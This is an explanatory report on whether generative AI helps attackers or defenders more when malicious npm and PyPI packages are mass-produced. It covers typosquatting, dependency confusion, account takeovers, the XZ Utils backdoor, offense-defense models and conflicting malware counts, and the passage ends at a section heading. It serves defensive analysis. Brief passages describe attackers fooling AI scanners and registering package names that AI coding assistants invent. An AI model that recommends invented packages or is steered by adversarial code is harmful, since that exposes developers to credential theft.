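# Does Generative AI Favor Attackers or Defenders When Malicious Open-Source Packages Are Mass-Produced?

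## How open-source packages are published, installed and poisoned

Open-source software is code that anyone may inspect, change and reuse. Much of it is shared as packages, which are bundles of code that developers install by name from a public registry. The largest registry is npm, which serves JavaScript. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) puts it at more than 3 million packages in September 2024. PyPI is the equivalent for Python. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. A fault in a popular package therefore soon affects many people.

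A malicious package contains code meant to harm whoever installs or runs it, often by stealing passwords and keys. Generative AI has made it easier for attackers to write such packages and for defenders to read and test packages of every kind. Which effect is greater depends partly on the AI and partly on much older arrangements for who may publish a package and how much an installer downloads and runs without the user's approval.

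### From a maintainer's code to a user's machine

A small library that reads dates might have a single volunteer maintainer, who keeps the source code in a version control system such as Git, which records every change. Strangers may propose changes, and the maintainer decides which to accept. A build system then fetches any other packages the build needs and turns the source into an archive ready for installation. The maintainer, or an automated pipeline using the maintainer's credentials, uploads the archive to the registry. Anyone can then install the library by typing its name.

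*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) maps this chain and counts 107 distinct ways to get malicious code into it. Participants often do not know one another, so an anonymous account can earn trust through steady good work and end up with a maintainer's powers. The archive on the registry is also separate from the public source code, so a careful user who reads the source may still install something else.

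Hardly anyone installs the date library directly. A developer asks for a web framework, the framework needs a calendar component, and the calendar component needs the date library. Each is a dependency, a package that another piece of software needs, and the installer works out the whole tree of dependencies and downloads it. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, measured these trees for 50 popular projects in each of ten programming ecosystems. The npm projects had an average of 30.9 direct dependencies and 52.8 indirect ones, while the PyPI projects had 4.2 and 6.1. (The npm count includes packages that only the project's own developers need.) Some projects have far more. In He and colleagues' sample of GitHub repositories, 26% had at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies. Nobody reads all that code before installing it, and Ladisa and colleagues conclude that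 users must trust the community to spot problems in time.

New versions also get installed without anyone choosing them. A project usually states a range of acceptable versions for each dependency, and the installer takes the newest release within that range. npm writes such a range by default when a developer adds a package. This lets security fixes spread automatically. If version 1.2.0 has a security hole and 1.2.1 repairs it, projects receive the repair without changing their stated range, but a poisoned 1.2.1 would reach them the same way. A lock file prevents this for a finished application by recording the exact version of every package in its dependency tree. But a package cannot pass its lock file on to the projects that depend on it, and the ranges apply again whenever a developer regenerates the file.

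An install script is code in a package that runs automatically when the package is installed. Legitimate packages use install scripts for tasks such as compiling a component to suit the machine. They appeal to attackers because the malicious code runs even if the victim never uses the package. For years npm ran these scripts by default. Trent (2026) reports in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that version 12 of npm's installer switched them off in July 2026 unless the developer approves them. Attackers can still put malicious code in the body of a package, where it runs when a program calls it.

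### Why registries publish first and check later

Most registries developed without any review before publication. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) compared PyPI, npm and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) and found that none had features for vetting packages. This was more a choice than an oversight. Anyone could publish a library without asking permission, and registries grew large because so many people did. Linux distributions have far smaller catalogues because their packagers select and prepare each component.

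The number of new packages now makes it hard to start reviewing them before publication. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026 gives a figure of 700 to 800 new projects a day, not counting new versions of existing ones. PyPI relies on outside researchers who scan packages after publication and on users who report suspicious ones. Its administrators then remove the package or quarantine it, which blocks further installs while they investigate. The time between publication and removal or quarantine is the package's exposure time.

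Most of the time that a malicious package is available can pass before anyone notices it. In 2017, eleven packages with misleading names stayed on PyPI for about three months. After the Slovak security authority reported them, the administrators removed them within 70 minutes.

Since July 2026 npm has been a partial exception. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), an automatic scan now examines each newly published package before anyone can install it. The scan typically adds about five minutes, and npm then releases the package, holds it for human review, or blocks it. It is uncertain how much malware this will catch. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, objects in *npm prepublication malware scanning* that npm was by its own account already scanning every version when several large campaigns got through. Scanning earlier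 shortens exposure only to the malicious packages that the scan recognises.

### How a malicious package reaches its users

According to *DONAPI* (2024), an attacker has to publish a malicious package, get people to install it, and get its code to run. The hard part is getting people to install it, because open registries make publishing easy and automatic installation often runs the code.

The easiest approach is to publish a new package under a deceptive name. Typosquatting means choosing a name that people easily mistake for a legitimate one. People can confuse names without mistyping them, and *AgentGuard* (2026) distinguishes near-identical spellings (colour-string for color-string) from rearranged words (nmap-python for python-nmap) and from names with similar meanings. A recent variant, slopsquatting, uses names that AI coding assistants have invented and recommend. Ladisa and colleagues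 consider name confusion relatively easy because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the genuine project. However, it reaches few people because it only works when somebody makes a mistake.

Dependency confusion works even when a developer types the right package name. Many companies keep private packages in an internal registry and let their installers check the public one as well. If an outsider publishes a public package under the same name as an internal one, a loosely configured installer may fetch the outsider's copy.

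In an account takeover, the attacker doesn't need a deceptive package name. They gain access to a maintainer's account or publishing system and use it to release a malicious version of a package that people already trust. According to OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026), the attacker gains the publisher's reputation and a place in every dependency tree that includes the package. One of 2026's victims, the JavaScript package axios, averages 108 million downloads a week. However, more people watch popular packages, and registries often pull their malicious versions fastest. Takeovers also remain a minority of cases. OpenSourceMalware classed fewer than 10% of each week's reports as takeovers through most of the first quarter of 2026, before a surge in May.

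PyPI's account of the LiteLLM takeover shows how quickly people can download a malicious release. LiteLLM is a Python package for connecting programs to language models. Attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromised security tool and released versions that harvested credentials on installation. The first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and the versions were quarantined 1 hour 12 minutes later. In those two and a half hours, people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were taking the latest available version.

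Attackers can also gain access to a package by deceiving a trusted maintainer. They did this in four takeovers since March 2025, including that of axios, according to Defense One's *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software*. Amazon's researchers attribute all four to one North Korean group, with medium confidence.

The most patient known attack is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. In 2021 an account under the name "Jia Tan" began sending the project useful improvements. The project had one overstretched maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022 other personas appeared on the mailing list. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) recounts that one of them complained about slow releases and pressured Collin. By December Jia Tan was merging changes alone. Przymus and Durieux reconstructed the whole record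 and found 2.6 years of activity, much of it legitimate routine work such as handling translations and maintaining the build system.

In early 2024 the attacker added a backdoor to XZ that targeted the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. It would have let the holder of a secret key past the login check. A crucial piece of it was in the release archive but not in the public Git source, the gap described above. On 28 March 2024 a Microsoft developer who worked on a database and had no connection to XZ noticed that logins were using too much processor time and traced the cause. The backdoor had not yet spread widely. Przymus and Durieux reasonably credit the discovery partly to luck. The attacker had gained the maintainer's powers without stealing an account, by contributing work that appeared to merit them.

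### What it means to favor one side

The phrase "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) quote an example in which a state must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, a balance of 3:1. They extend the idea to cyberattacks but warn that a balance exists only relative to a particular objective and particular actors.

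Researchers also define the offense-defense balance in other ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including the extent of the damage, and doubts that deciding which side is favored is of much use when the goal is to push the balance toward defense in any case. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton argues that any measure must count the value of an operation as well as its cost to both sides. For malicious packages, it is best to define the balance narrowly, as the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. Under this definition, packages that nobody installs are failed attacks, however many there are and however little each one cost.

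Ladisa and colleagues repeat defenders' old complaint that an attacker needs only one weakness while the defender must cover everything. This is true of the supply chain as a whole, but registries also give defenders an advantage. If one user spots a malicious package, administrators can quarantine it, which stops new installs everywhere at once.

### When a malicious package pays

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, start from a simple economic premise: if another dollar spent on attacking brings in less than a dollar, the attack does not happen. Applied to packages, the premise yields a model, which is this reference's own and deliberately crude. A malicious package pays when

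installs per hour × hours of exposure × value per victim > cost of making and publishing it.

Here "installs" means installs of the malicious version, and "value" is an average over all of them, including the many that yield nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a package with a misleading name gets 10 installs an hour, survives for 20 hours and earns an average of $1 per install. It brings in $200, so if it cost $400 to make, the attacker loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same package earns twice what it cost. If faster review then removes it after 8 hours, it brings in only $80 and loses money again. The time the package must survive to break even has fallen from 40 hours to 10, so defenders must remove it four times as fast to offset a cost that has dropped to a quarter.

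Lower production costs matter most for malicious packages that barely make a profit. They matter much less for a takeover like LiteLLM's, where the malicious versions were downloaded roughly 47,000 times an hour and the code probably cost little to write compared with what the attackers could gain. The return from such an attack depends mainly on exposure and value.

AI first lowers the attacker's cost, but it may also raise installs. Defense One reports that Amazon's researchers warn of polished code, convincing documentation and fake developer profiles. Human or automated review shortens exposure. An installer rule called a dependency cooldown ignores versions published within the last few days, which cuts installs during the hours when a malicious version is most likely to be live. Another rule, blocking install scripts, reduces the value of an install to the attacker because some victims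 will never run the code.

Value varies the most of the four terms. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use a developer's stolen credentials to poison that developer's packages, which then steal more credentials. A victim who maintains a popular package may therefore be worth as much to an attacker as thousands who don't. The model omits the risk of arrest, which Murphy and Stone think deters more attacks than money alone would explain. It also fits poorly when the attacker is a government that wants access, not profit.

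The XZ Utils backdoor is an extreme case for this model. Almost all of the effort went into two and a half years of plausible, helpful work, and users' exposure ended before the attacker could gain anything from the backdoor. Few attackers can sustain that much work without a return. Przymus and Durieux worry that growing automation in software engineering could make such attacks simpler, which in the model would mean that attackers need less effort to build trust over a long period.

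## Three views of whom generative AI favors

Generative AI could change every term in the model of when a malicious package is profitable, and researchers disagree about which will change most. Some expect cheap, well-disguised attacks to outpace any review. Others expect automated review of every package to hurt attackers more than AI helps them. A third group thinks the outcome depends less on the AI than on who sets the rules, who pays and who gets the defensive tools. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and several offer arguments for two of them.

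Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University assembled the fullest list of arguments in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn took nine arguments for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage from earlier writing, and asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each. He does not weigh them against one another, and concludes that there is "no single answer". Most of the arguments assume that an intruder is breaking into a guarded network. Victims download malicious packages themselves, so the arguments need some adapting. A few don't apply, such as the argument that attackers hold back for fear of starting a wider conflict. Others fit package registries better than the networks Lohn had in mind.

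### AI favors attackers

The case for attackers has four premises:

1. AI makes it nearly free to produce another version of a malicious package, complete with documentation and a believable author.
2. AI removes the clumsy text and careless work that used to give attackers away.
3. An attacker needs only one success, while defenders have to stop every attempt.
4. The people who check packages and contributions do not speed up as much as attackers do.

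Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has publicly argued much of this. He predicted that 2026 would bring the first major breach orchestrated by AI, according to TFiR's *Why 2026 Will Bring AI-Orchestrated Breaches and a Global Compliance Wave*. At the KubeCon Europe conference in 2026, Robinson stood by the prediction, Techzine reports, although the breach had not yet happened. "What we're going through today with AI is bananas," he said there, according to Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point*. It will be hard to tell whether the prediction has come true, because a large attack can use AI at one step and people at all the others.

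Robinson's reasons are more useful than the date. Since the XZ Utils backdoor, the OpenSSF has seen the same pattern on other projects, in which one account submits a bad change and a group of fake accounts praises it in the comments. According to Techzine, language models have made fake contributors easy to create, while checking whether a contributor is real takes a maintainer as much work as before, or more. An attacker who could automate the patient work behind the XZ backdoor might try it on fifty projects at once and abandon the ones that went badly.

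Maintainers also have less attention to spare. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes an autonomous agent, OpenClaw, that lets almost anyone search open-source projects for possible bugs and submit reports. Robinson told Axios that many submitters can no longer answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. According to Techzine, a rambling AI-written report takes two to eight hours to work through. Even reports sent without malice can help an attacker, because worn-out volunteers may start accepting changes they should have refused.

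Much of the testimony for the second premise concerns phishing, messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Sonatype's *The Great Shift* says AI makes "highly authentic phishing campaigns trivial to produce" and expects attackers to aim them at maintainers of popular packages. Sonatype sells supply-chain security tools, so it has an interest in the warning. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, Withers (2025) quotes a security executive who recalled older phishing messages as "littered with typos". Better phishing is directly relevant to takeovers but less relevant to how the packages themselves look. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon sees generative AI changing the look of packages too.

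Withers cites a finding that by 2018 up to 94% of malicious programs could already rewrite their own code while still doing the same harm. Recognising exact copies had therefore failed as a defence years before chatbots. Generative AI also makes it easy to vary what people read, such as a package's description, its documentation and its author's history. If that is right, AI helps attackers most where a person judges the package, and rather less against a scanner that analyses what the code does.

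Lohn's first argument that AI favors offense is that "attackers only need one success." In Lohn's example, a superior defensive AI identifies and blocks a million ways of attacking, while an inferior attacking AI finds only a thousand. If just one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker gets in. Volume also favors attackers, because defenders facing ten times as many attempts must cut each attempt's chance of success to a tenth to keep the number of successes from rising.

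Making more attempts helps attackers less when the attempts resemble one another. A hundred unrelated attempts with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, but the chance is lower for a hundred variants of the same package, because a scanner that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 1, since the variants have to differ in ways that affect detection. One success may be enough for a spy who wants access to one company, but a thief usually needs many installs.

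Two more of Lohn's arguments for an attacker advantage apply especially strongly to packages. First, targets are easy to find. A registry openly lists its packages and their download counts, so an attacker can see which maintainers are worth deceiving. Second, defenders depend on shared components, such as popular packages. Lohn adds that AI may make mistakes more uniform, because a few models now make choices that many separate programmers used to make. Techzine reports that different AI systems make up the same nonexistent package names. This uniformity helps slopsquatters predict which names to register.

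Others have reached the same conclusion about hacking in general. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that AI agents will benefit attackers more than defenders. It proposes that defenders build their own attacking agents and use them on their own systems first, which would make little sense if the advantage were fixed. Robinson is also partly optimistic. In a guide from the OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, Robinson and two co-authors call AI both "an enormous opportunity" and "a mounting operational challenge" (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*).

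### AI favors defenders

The opportunity is the starting point of the opposite case, which also has four premises:

5. Every package passes through a registry, where a machine can inspect it before release or soon afterwards.
6. One detection protects everyone who has not yet installed the package.
7. Defenders can find and fix flaws in their own code, often before attackers see it.
8. An attack takes several steps, and making one step cheaper achieves little if another is the bottleneck.

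Withers accepts a version of this for cybersecurity as a whole, writing that AI capabilities "will tend to favor defenders on the margin". Attackers have traditionally been faster than human defenders, and networks have been too large for people to watch. AI addresses both problems because it can continuously examine huge amounts of data and react as fast as an automated attack.

Two of Lohn's arguments for defenders apply especially well to package registries. The first is that "defenders determine the digital terrain", much as a castle's builder decides where the walls go. The second is that defenders can observe their own networks. A company's security team can do both within the company, while a registry does both for millions of developers at once because it writes the rules for publication and receives every published file.

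A third argument applies only partly to package registries. Lohn points out that an intruder inside a victim's network has to work with small, quiet programs, while the defender can run the largest AI model it can afford. A registry can run a large model on a suspicious package, but the attacker could also have used one to write it, because they were working on their own computers and had no need to stay quiet. The attacker faces the disadvantage Lohn describes only once the code is running on a victim's machine.

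Inspection helps only if the inspector recognises malicious code. Lohn warns that attackers can deceive AI models into missing things that are there, and that more capable models have historically been harder to secure against this. Inspectors can also block legitimate activity. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes a hypothetical retailer whose new AI security system performs perfectly for ten months, then mistakes the busiest shopping day of the year for an attack and shuts out millions of customers. A registry that wrongly blocks a popular package would stop other people's software from building. Registries therefore need more reliable tools than attackers do, since an attacker can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten.

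The sixth premise corresponds to Lohn's argument that "there are more defenders than attackers". Defenders can share what they find, while attackers who share their methods risk informing defenders. Withers makes the same point about training data, which defenders can pool and secretive attackers usually cannot. One of the experts Golden Gate Institute consulted described the effect on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to the expert, when a cheap new method appears, every gang uses it at once, and the spike in attacks ends within a couple of weeks because the gangs run out of vulnerable victims.

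Sharing is faster still on a registry, because a quarantine takes effect everywhere at once, but it comes too late for anyone who has already installed the package, as happened in the LiteLLM takeover. Techzine reports that standard scanners can catch a malicious package once somebody has identified and logged it, but that maintainers on smaller code-hosting sites lack the scanning available on the largest ones. Attackers can also easily produce new versions of a package, which will get past a detection that describes only the earlier version's exact code but may not get past one that describes what the code does or who published it.

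The seventh premise is the strongest in the wider debate about AI and hacking. Developers can examine software before anyone else has it, so a tool that finds bugs quickly gives them a "head start", as Golden Gate Institute calls it. The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, lists uses for AI during development: scanning code and dependencies, ranking the findings by danger, proposing patches and writing tests for them. Lohn suggests that AI might even help programmers write provably secure software, which would leave even a superhuman attacker with fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

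This premise matters less for malicious packages, however. A package with a misleading name exploits no bug, so people would still install it by mistake even if all code were flawless. Fixing flaws does help against takeovers that begin with a weakness in a build system. Lohn notes that installing patches usually takes much longer than writing them, and thinks AI could do the most good by speeding up installation. But faster installation would also spread poisoned releases faster.

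The eighth premise is economic. Golden Gate Institute calls a step "rate-limiting" if it limits the number of attacks. Automating any other step changes little. The bottleneck for malicious packages has been installs, not publishing, so an attacker who can now publish a thousand packages may still find few victims. More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack, trace it to its source and close the accounts involved.

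This argument weakens the more attackers use AI to improve their attacks rather than just multiply them. Golden Gate Institute itself expects the most damage from capabilities that raise an attack's quality, because a better attack reaches more victims without the extra noise. AI could raise quality by producing a convincing fake contributor or a phishing message that fools a careful maintainer, but not by producing a thousand near-identical packages.

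### The model matters less than rules, money and who receives the defense

Both cases so far treat "attackers" and "defenders" as two teams whose tools improve. The third view begins with the differences within each team:

9. The rules of registries and installers decide how much harm a malicious package can do, whoever or whatever wrote it.
10. Organizations with money and skilled staff adopt defensive AI first.
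11. Attackers look for the ones that have not.

Withers writes that the advantage is "not predetermined" and that decisions about research and deployment can shape it. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so this claim is Withers's own. Withers says that AI tends to help defenders for now, but describes three trends that could reverse this. The trends get more space than the defenders' case because a reversal would be so destabilizing, and Withers does not say that the evidence for a reversal is stronger.

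The first trend is the rising cost of running the best models. Older security software cost almost nothing to run once written, but the newest AI systems do better the longer they work on a problem, which makes them more expensive to run. By Withers' figures, the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but new, expensive models keep replacing the best ones. A defender has to pay to cover everything it protects, while an attacker pays only for the part it attacks. Registries have this problem because they must read every package, while an attacker needs to perfect only one.

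The second trend, the automation of entire attacks, worries Withers mainly because it would let governments time cyberattacks to support an invasion. This matters less for malicious packages because attackers who publish them rarely need to attack at a particular time. The third trend, the unreliability of AI systems, hurts defenders more, including package registries, because they have more to lose from a mistake.

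Murphy and Stone have developed the tenth and eleventh premises in the most detail. They divide companies into two kinds. "Leading-edge organizations", such as the largest technology firms, treat security as essential, employ experts and can adopt a new defense quickly. "Trailing-edge organizations", which are common, run old software, leave security jobs unfilled and install patches late. The paper cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

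In Murphy and Stone's account, a company with little to steal could reasonably expect to be left alone, because skilled attackers are scarce and vulnerable companies are plentiful. AI changes this by replacing scarce human labor. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 companies would each yield an attacker $5,000 and another 10,000 would each yield $200. At $1,000 per attack, only the first 100 are worth attacking, but at $100, all 10,100 are. The richest targets face the same attackers as before, and nearly all of the new attacks fall on companies that had reasonably decided not to prepare.

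The paper adds that AI will shorten the time attackers need to exploit a newly discovered flaw. Trailing-edge companies would then have to become faster than today's best defenders. Murphy and Stone expect many to spend more on security only after an attack has hurt them, as companies tend to do now.

This argument is somewhat weaker for packages, because a registry's defenses cover everyone who uses it. A company with no security staff benefits from a quarantine as much as Google does. Slow updating can even help by acting as an unplanned dependency cooldown, though it also leaves old security holes open for longer. But a poorly staffed company is still at a disadvantage after an infection, because it may never find out that it installed the bad version, while a well-staffed one can check and replace any stolen passwords that day.

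Among trailing-edge defenders, the maintainers may matter most for open source. A volunteer with no security budget can be responsible for a package that leading-edge companies install every day, and an attacker who cannot get into those companies directly can target the volunteer instead. This is a reason to fund shared defenses. The Eclipse Foundation wants Europe to treat the AI-assisted security of open-source software as common infrastructure, which would bring defensive tools to projects that could not buy them.

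Efforts to help defenders can also help attackers, however. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that defensive tools, such as programs that find flaws, may also speed up attacks, and says that how to steer the balance remains an open question. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may create another risk because it will require manufacturers to send their security fixes back to the open-source projects they use. Techzine warns that when a flaw turns up in a popular component, thousands of manufacturers may submit fixes at once, and an attacker needs only one subtly malicious fix to get through among them.

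The third view also risks explaining any outcome, since its holders can attribute either side's success to the quality of the rules. To make it testable, they have to claim that changing the rules alone alters the number of victims more than changing the AI alone. npm's recent changes to scanning and install scripts make that claim easier to examine.

### Could attackers gain first and defenders later?

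The first two views might both be right at different times. Garfinkel and Dafoe reached this possibility in 2019 by asking what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. Their main example from computing is the search for zero-days, flaws in software that its developers do not yet know about. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If each side's discoveries are random and unrelated to the other's, then

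flaws the attacker can use = A × (N − D) / N.

The number of usable flaws an attacker can expect is the number it finds multiplied by the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw. Suppose a program has 10 flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each finds 1, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. The figure rises to 2.5 if each finds 5, then falls to 0.9 if each finds 9 and to zero if each finds all 10. Extra effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. AI has the same effect when both sides use it, because a better tool for finding bugs is equivalent to more effort.

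Garfinkel and Dafoe are cautious about where the world is on the curve. They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, partly because two sides using similar tools may find the same flaws, which favors the defender. The long-term result depends on flaws running low, and the model assumes that nobody adds new ones. But developers add them constantly, sometimes in the patches that fix old ones, as Murphy and Stone observe. Lohn notes that the rate of discovery so far would be consistent with an endless supply. Defenders win in the long run only if they remove flaws faster than programmers create them.

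The model fits flaws in legitimate packages well enough, but it fits malicious packages badly because they don't meet all the conditions that Garfinkel and Dafoe give for the pattern to appear. Attackers must at first be able to find gaps in the defense, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. Registries meet both conditions. The pattern also requires that a defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there, and that the defender can cover every point with enough investment. A program's flaws exist before the attacker arrives, so a defender can hope to find them all, whereas an attacker who publishes a malicious package creates a new point of attack. A registry can still inspect every package, as npm now tries to, but even a full inspection may not reveal that a package is malicious.

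Floods of packages look more like another of their cases, missiles fired at a ship. Each defensive missile has some chance of hitting the incoming missile it is aimed at. If both sides double their missiles, each incoming missile faces as many shots as before, so twice as many get through. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker, however much they have already invested. Similarly, a scanner that catches 90% of malicious packages would miss 100 if there were 1,000 and 1,000 if there were 10,000, even if it examined each one just as carefully.

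A registry has an advantage over the ship because most of the packages it scans are harmless, so extra malicious ones add little work. If 750 harmless packages and 50 malicious ones arrive in a day, doubling the malicious ones adds about 6% to the work. The registry can also add a second check. If a tenfold flood raises the number of missed packages from 100 to 1,000, a second check that catches 90% of them brings the number back to 100. The second check helps much less if both scanners rely on similar models, because they will tend to miss the same packages. The registry's disadvantage is that it doesn't know which packages are hostile, so each new check also runs on all the harmless ones and raises false alarms.

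Takeovers fit the original pattern better, because the points of attack are the limited number of accounts and build systems that can publish popular packages. With enough money and the right rules, defenders could protect them all. That might not stop every attack, because a patient stranger can still fool a maintainer whose login security is excellent. The theory also assumes that defenders invest as the stakes rise, but Murphy and Stone expect that trailing-edge organizations will not.

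### Where the views part

The three views make different predictions about matters of fact, and seven questions separate them.

1. Do more malicious packages mean more victims? The attackers' case needs the answer to be yes, at least roughly in proportion. If installs are the bottleneck, as premise 8 says, thousands of extra packages could add almost none.

2. How often do misspelled and invented names catch anybody? Cheap packages with new names depend on mistakes by users or their AI assistants. If such mistakes are rare, or if assistants stop making them, an attacker gains little from being able to register names by the thousand.

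3. What has AI added to attacks that have already happened? Robinson and Sonatype expect better deception and faster work. It is also possible that the worst incidents used methods that would have succeeded without AI.

4. How well do automated scanners tell malicious packages from ordinary ones? Defenders need high recall and few false alarms together, on packages written to fool the scanner. An inspection point that every package passes is worth only as much as the inspection.

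5. Can review keep up with the number of packages? Running a model on everything costs money, and people still have to settle the doubtful cases. Premise 4 holds that those people will fall behind, while the defenders' case expects machines to leave them only a small remainder.

6. Does automated bug finding help defenders more than attackers? Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve allows either answer. It depends on how many flaws remain, how quickly developers repair them and how quickly users install the repairs.

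7. What can registry and installer rules stop? On the third view a dependency cooldown or a block on install scripts should protect people from human and AI attackers alike, including people who have never bought a security product. If attackers simply move to methods that the rules don't cover, the quality of the AI on each side matters more.

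## Whether more malicious packages mean more victims

The number of malicious packages has grown, but figures for victims are much scarcer, and most of them concern a few hijacked packages that already had users. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) comes close to saying that publishing more malicious packages catches more victims, describing attackers who rely "less on individual mistakes and more on scale, momentum, and volume".

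### Why the counts disagree

Sonatype logged 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025. ReversingLabs (2026), another security company, reported a 73% rise in detections for the same year, but from a far smaller base. Its *RL SSCS Report 2026* (2026) counts 10,819 malicious packages on npm, nearly 90% of the company's detections, which implies about 12,000 in all. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* (2026), which indexes packages by attack campaign, lists 111 for the year, so Sonatype's count is about 4,000 times as large.

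OpenSourceMalware's database of about 166,000 threats is a running total up to May 2026, not a count of one year's new packages. It holds 146,237 records for npm, 10,940 for PyPI and 4,239 for other kinds of package. The remaining 4,600 or so are presumably the code repositories, web domains and cryptocurrency wallets that the site also tracks.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each tracker defines "malicious", and Sonatype's definition is very broad. It put 55.9% of its 2025 packages under "repository abuse", which includes packages that exist to collect cryptocurrency rewards or clicks on spam links. Another 27.5% were "potentially unwanted", such as empty packages and demonstrations with passwords left in the code. Sonatype says these don't necessarily harm whoever installs them. Packages that steal passwords and keys made up 3.9%, those that send out details of the victim's machine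 5.7%, and those that fetch further malware 2.7%. (These may be shares of labels rather than packages, since the categories add up to 100% even though Sonatype lets a package carry several labels.) ReversingLabs cannot have counted most of the reward-farming packages, because a single flood of them was more than ten times the company's npm total for the year.

Trackers also have to decide whether to count packages whose intent is unclear. OpenSourceMalware's *Active Malware Campaigns in January-May 2026* (2026) describes 183 packages that imitated the internal tools of Russian companies and sent out data from the machines that installed them. Four npm accounts published them from late May 2026. But the main account had a history of bug bounty hunting under the same names, and two of the packages included notes that they were tests. OpenSourceMalware could not tell whether this was an attack,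 unsanctioned research or an authorized exercise that went too far.

Floods, in which someone automatically publishes hundreds or thousands of packages, affect the totals even more. Sonatype's *Malware Targeting Developers Reaches 845K Packages* (2025) reports 16,279 new packages for the second quarter of 2025, and Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q3 2025* (2025) reports 34,319 for the third. The fourth-quarter count was 394,877, about 87% of the year's total, and Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* attributes most of the jump to one automated campaign. Sonatype (2026) found only 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026.

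The number of packages that steal something changed much less than the overall count. If 3.9% of the 2025 packages stole passwords and keys, that was about 17,700 packages, or an average of 4,400 per quarter. Sonatype found about 4,200 in the first quarter of 2026, after its overall count had fallen by 94%. The overall count then rose sharply again. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) reports more than 1.8 million packages logged by the end of June, which would mean roughly 450,000 new ones in three months. Repository abuse was again among the main causes, and Sonatype now warns that "quantity alone cannot function as a proper risk model".

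The data company Databricks found the same pattern with a stricter definition. Its researchers studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. They accepted a detection by their own scanner only if other evidence, such as a public advisory or an analyst's review, supported it. The monthly count still varied fifteenfold, and a single campaign accounted for 78% of August's malicious versions. When the researchers counted each campaign as one actor, the rate stayed steady relative to all npm publishing. A jump in malicious packages may therefore mean only that one group has automated its publishing.

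### A flood that needed no victims

Most of the jump in Sonatype's count of malicious packages in late 2025 came from packages made to exploit tea.xyz, a blockchain-based scheme in which open-source developers can earn cryptocurrency if their packages appear useful to other projects. People farming these rewards used software to create packages with little or no working code, make them depend on one another in circles so that they appeared to be in use, and link them to the farmers' wallets.

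On 24 October 2025, AWS added a detection rule that began flagging token-farming packages within days, according to its *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025). By 12 November, its researchers had found more than 150,000 packages that several developer accounts had published in coordination. Sonatype had reported an earlier wave of 15,000 in April 2024. Sonatype says the later campaign created a package every seven seconds. At that rate, one script would make 150,000 in about twelve days.

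AWS calls the packages malicious but says they contain no overtly malicious code. The harms it lists are a registry cluttered with junk, wasted storage and bandwidth, a bad example to others, and needless dependencies that could cause trouble later. These harms are real, but most of them fall on registry operators and the reward scheme, not on people who install packages. AWS worked with the OpenSSF, which gave each package a public malware identifier, usually within 30 minutes, so that companies could block it. Malware counts based on those identifiers therefore include all 150,000 packages.

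In the simple model of when a malicious package is profitable, income depends on installs. Token farming avoids that limit because the reward scheme pays for apparent popularity, which farmers can fake by publishing more packages. They can therefore make more money from more packages without finding more victims.

### An empty flood and an armed one

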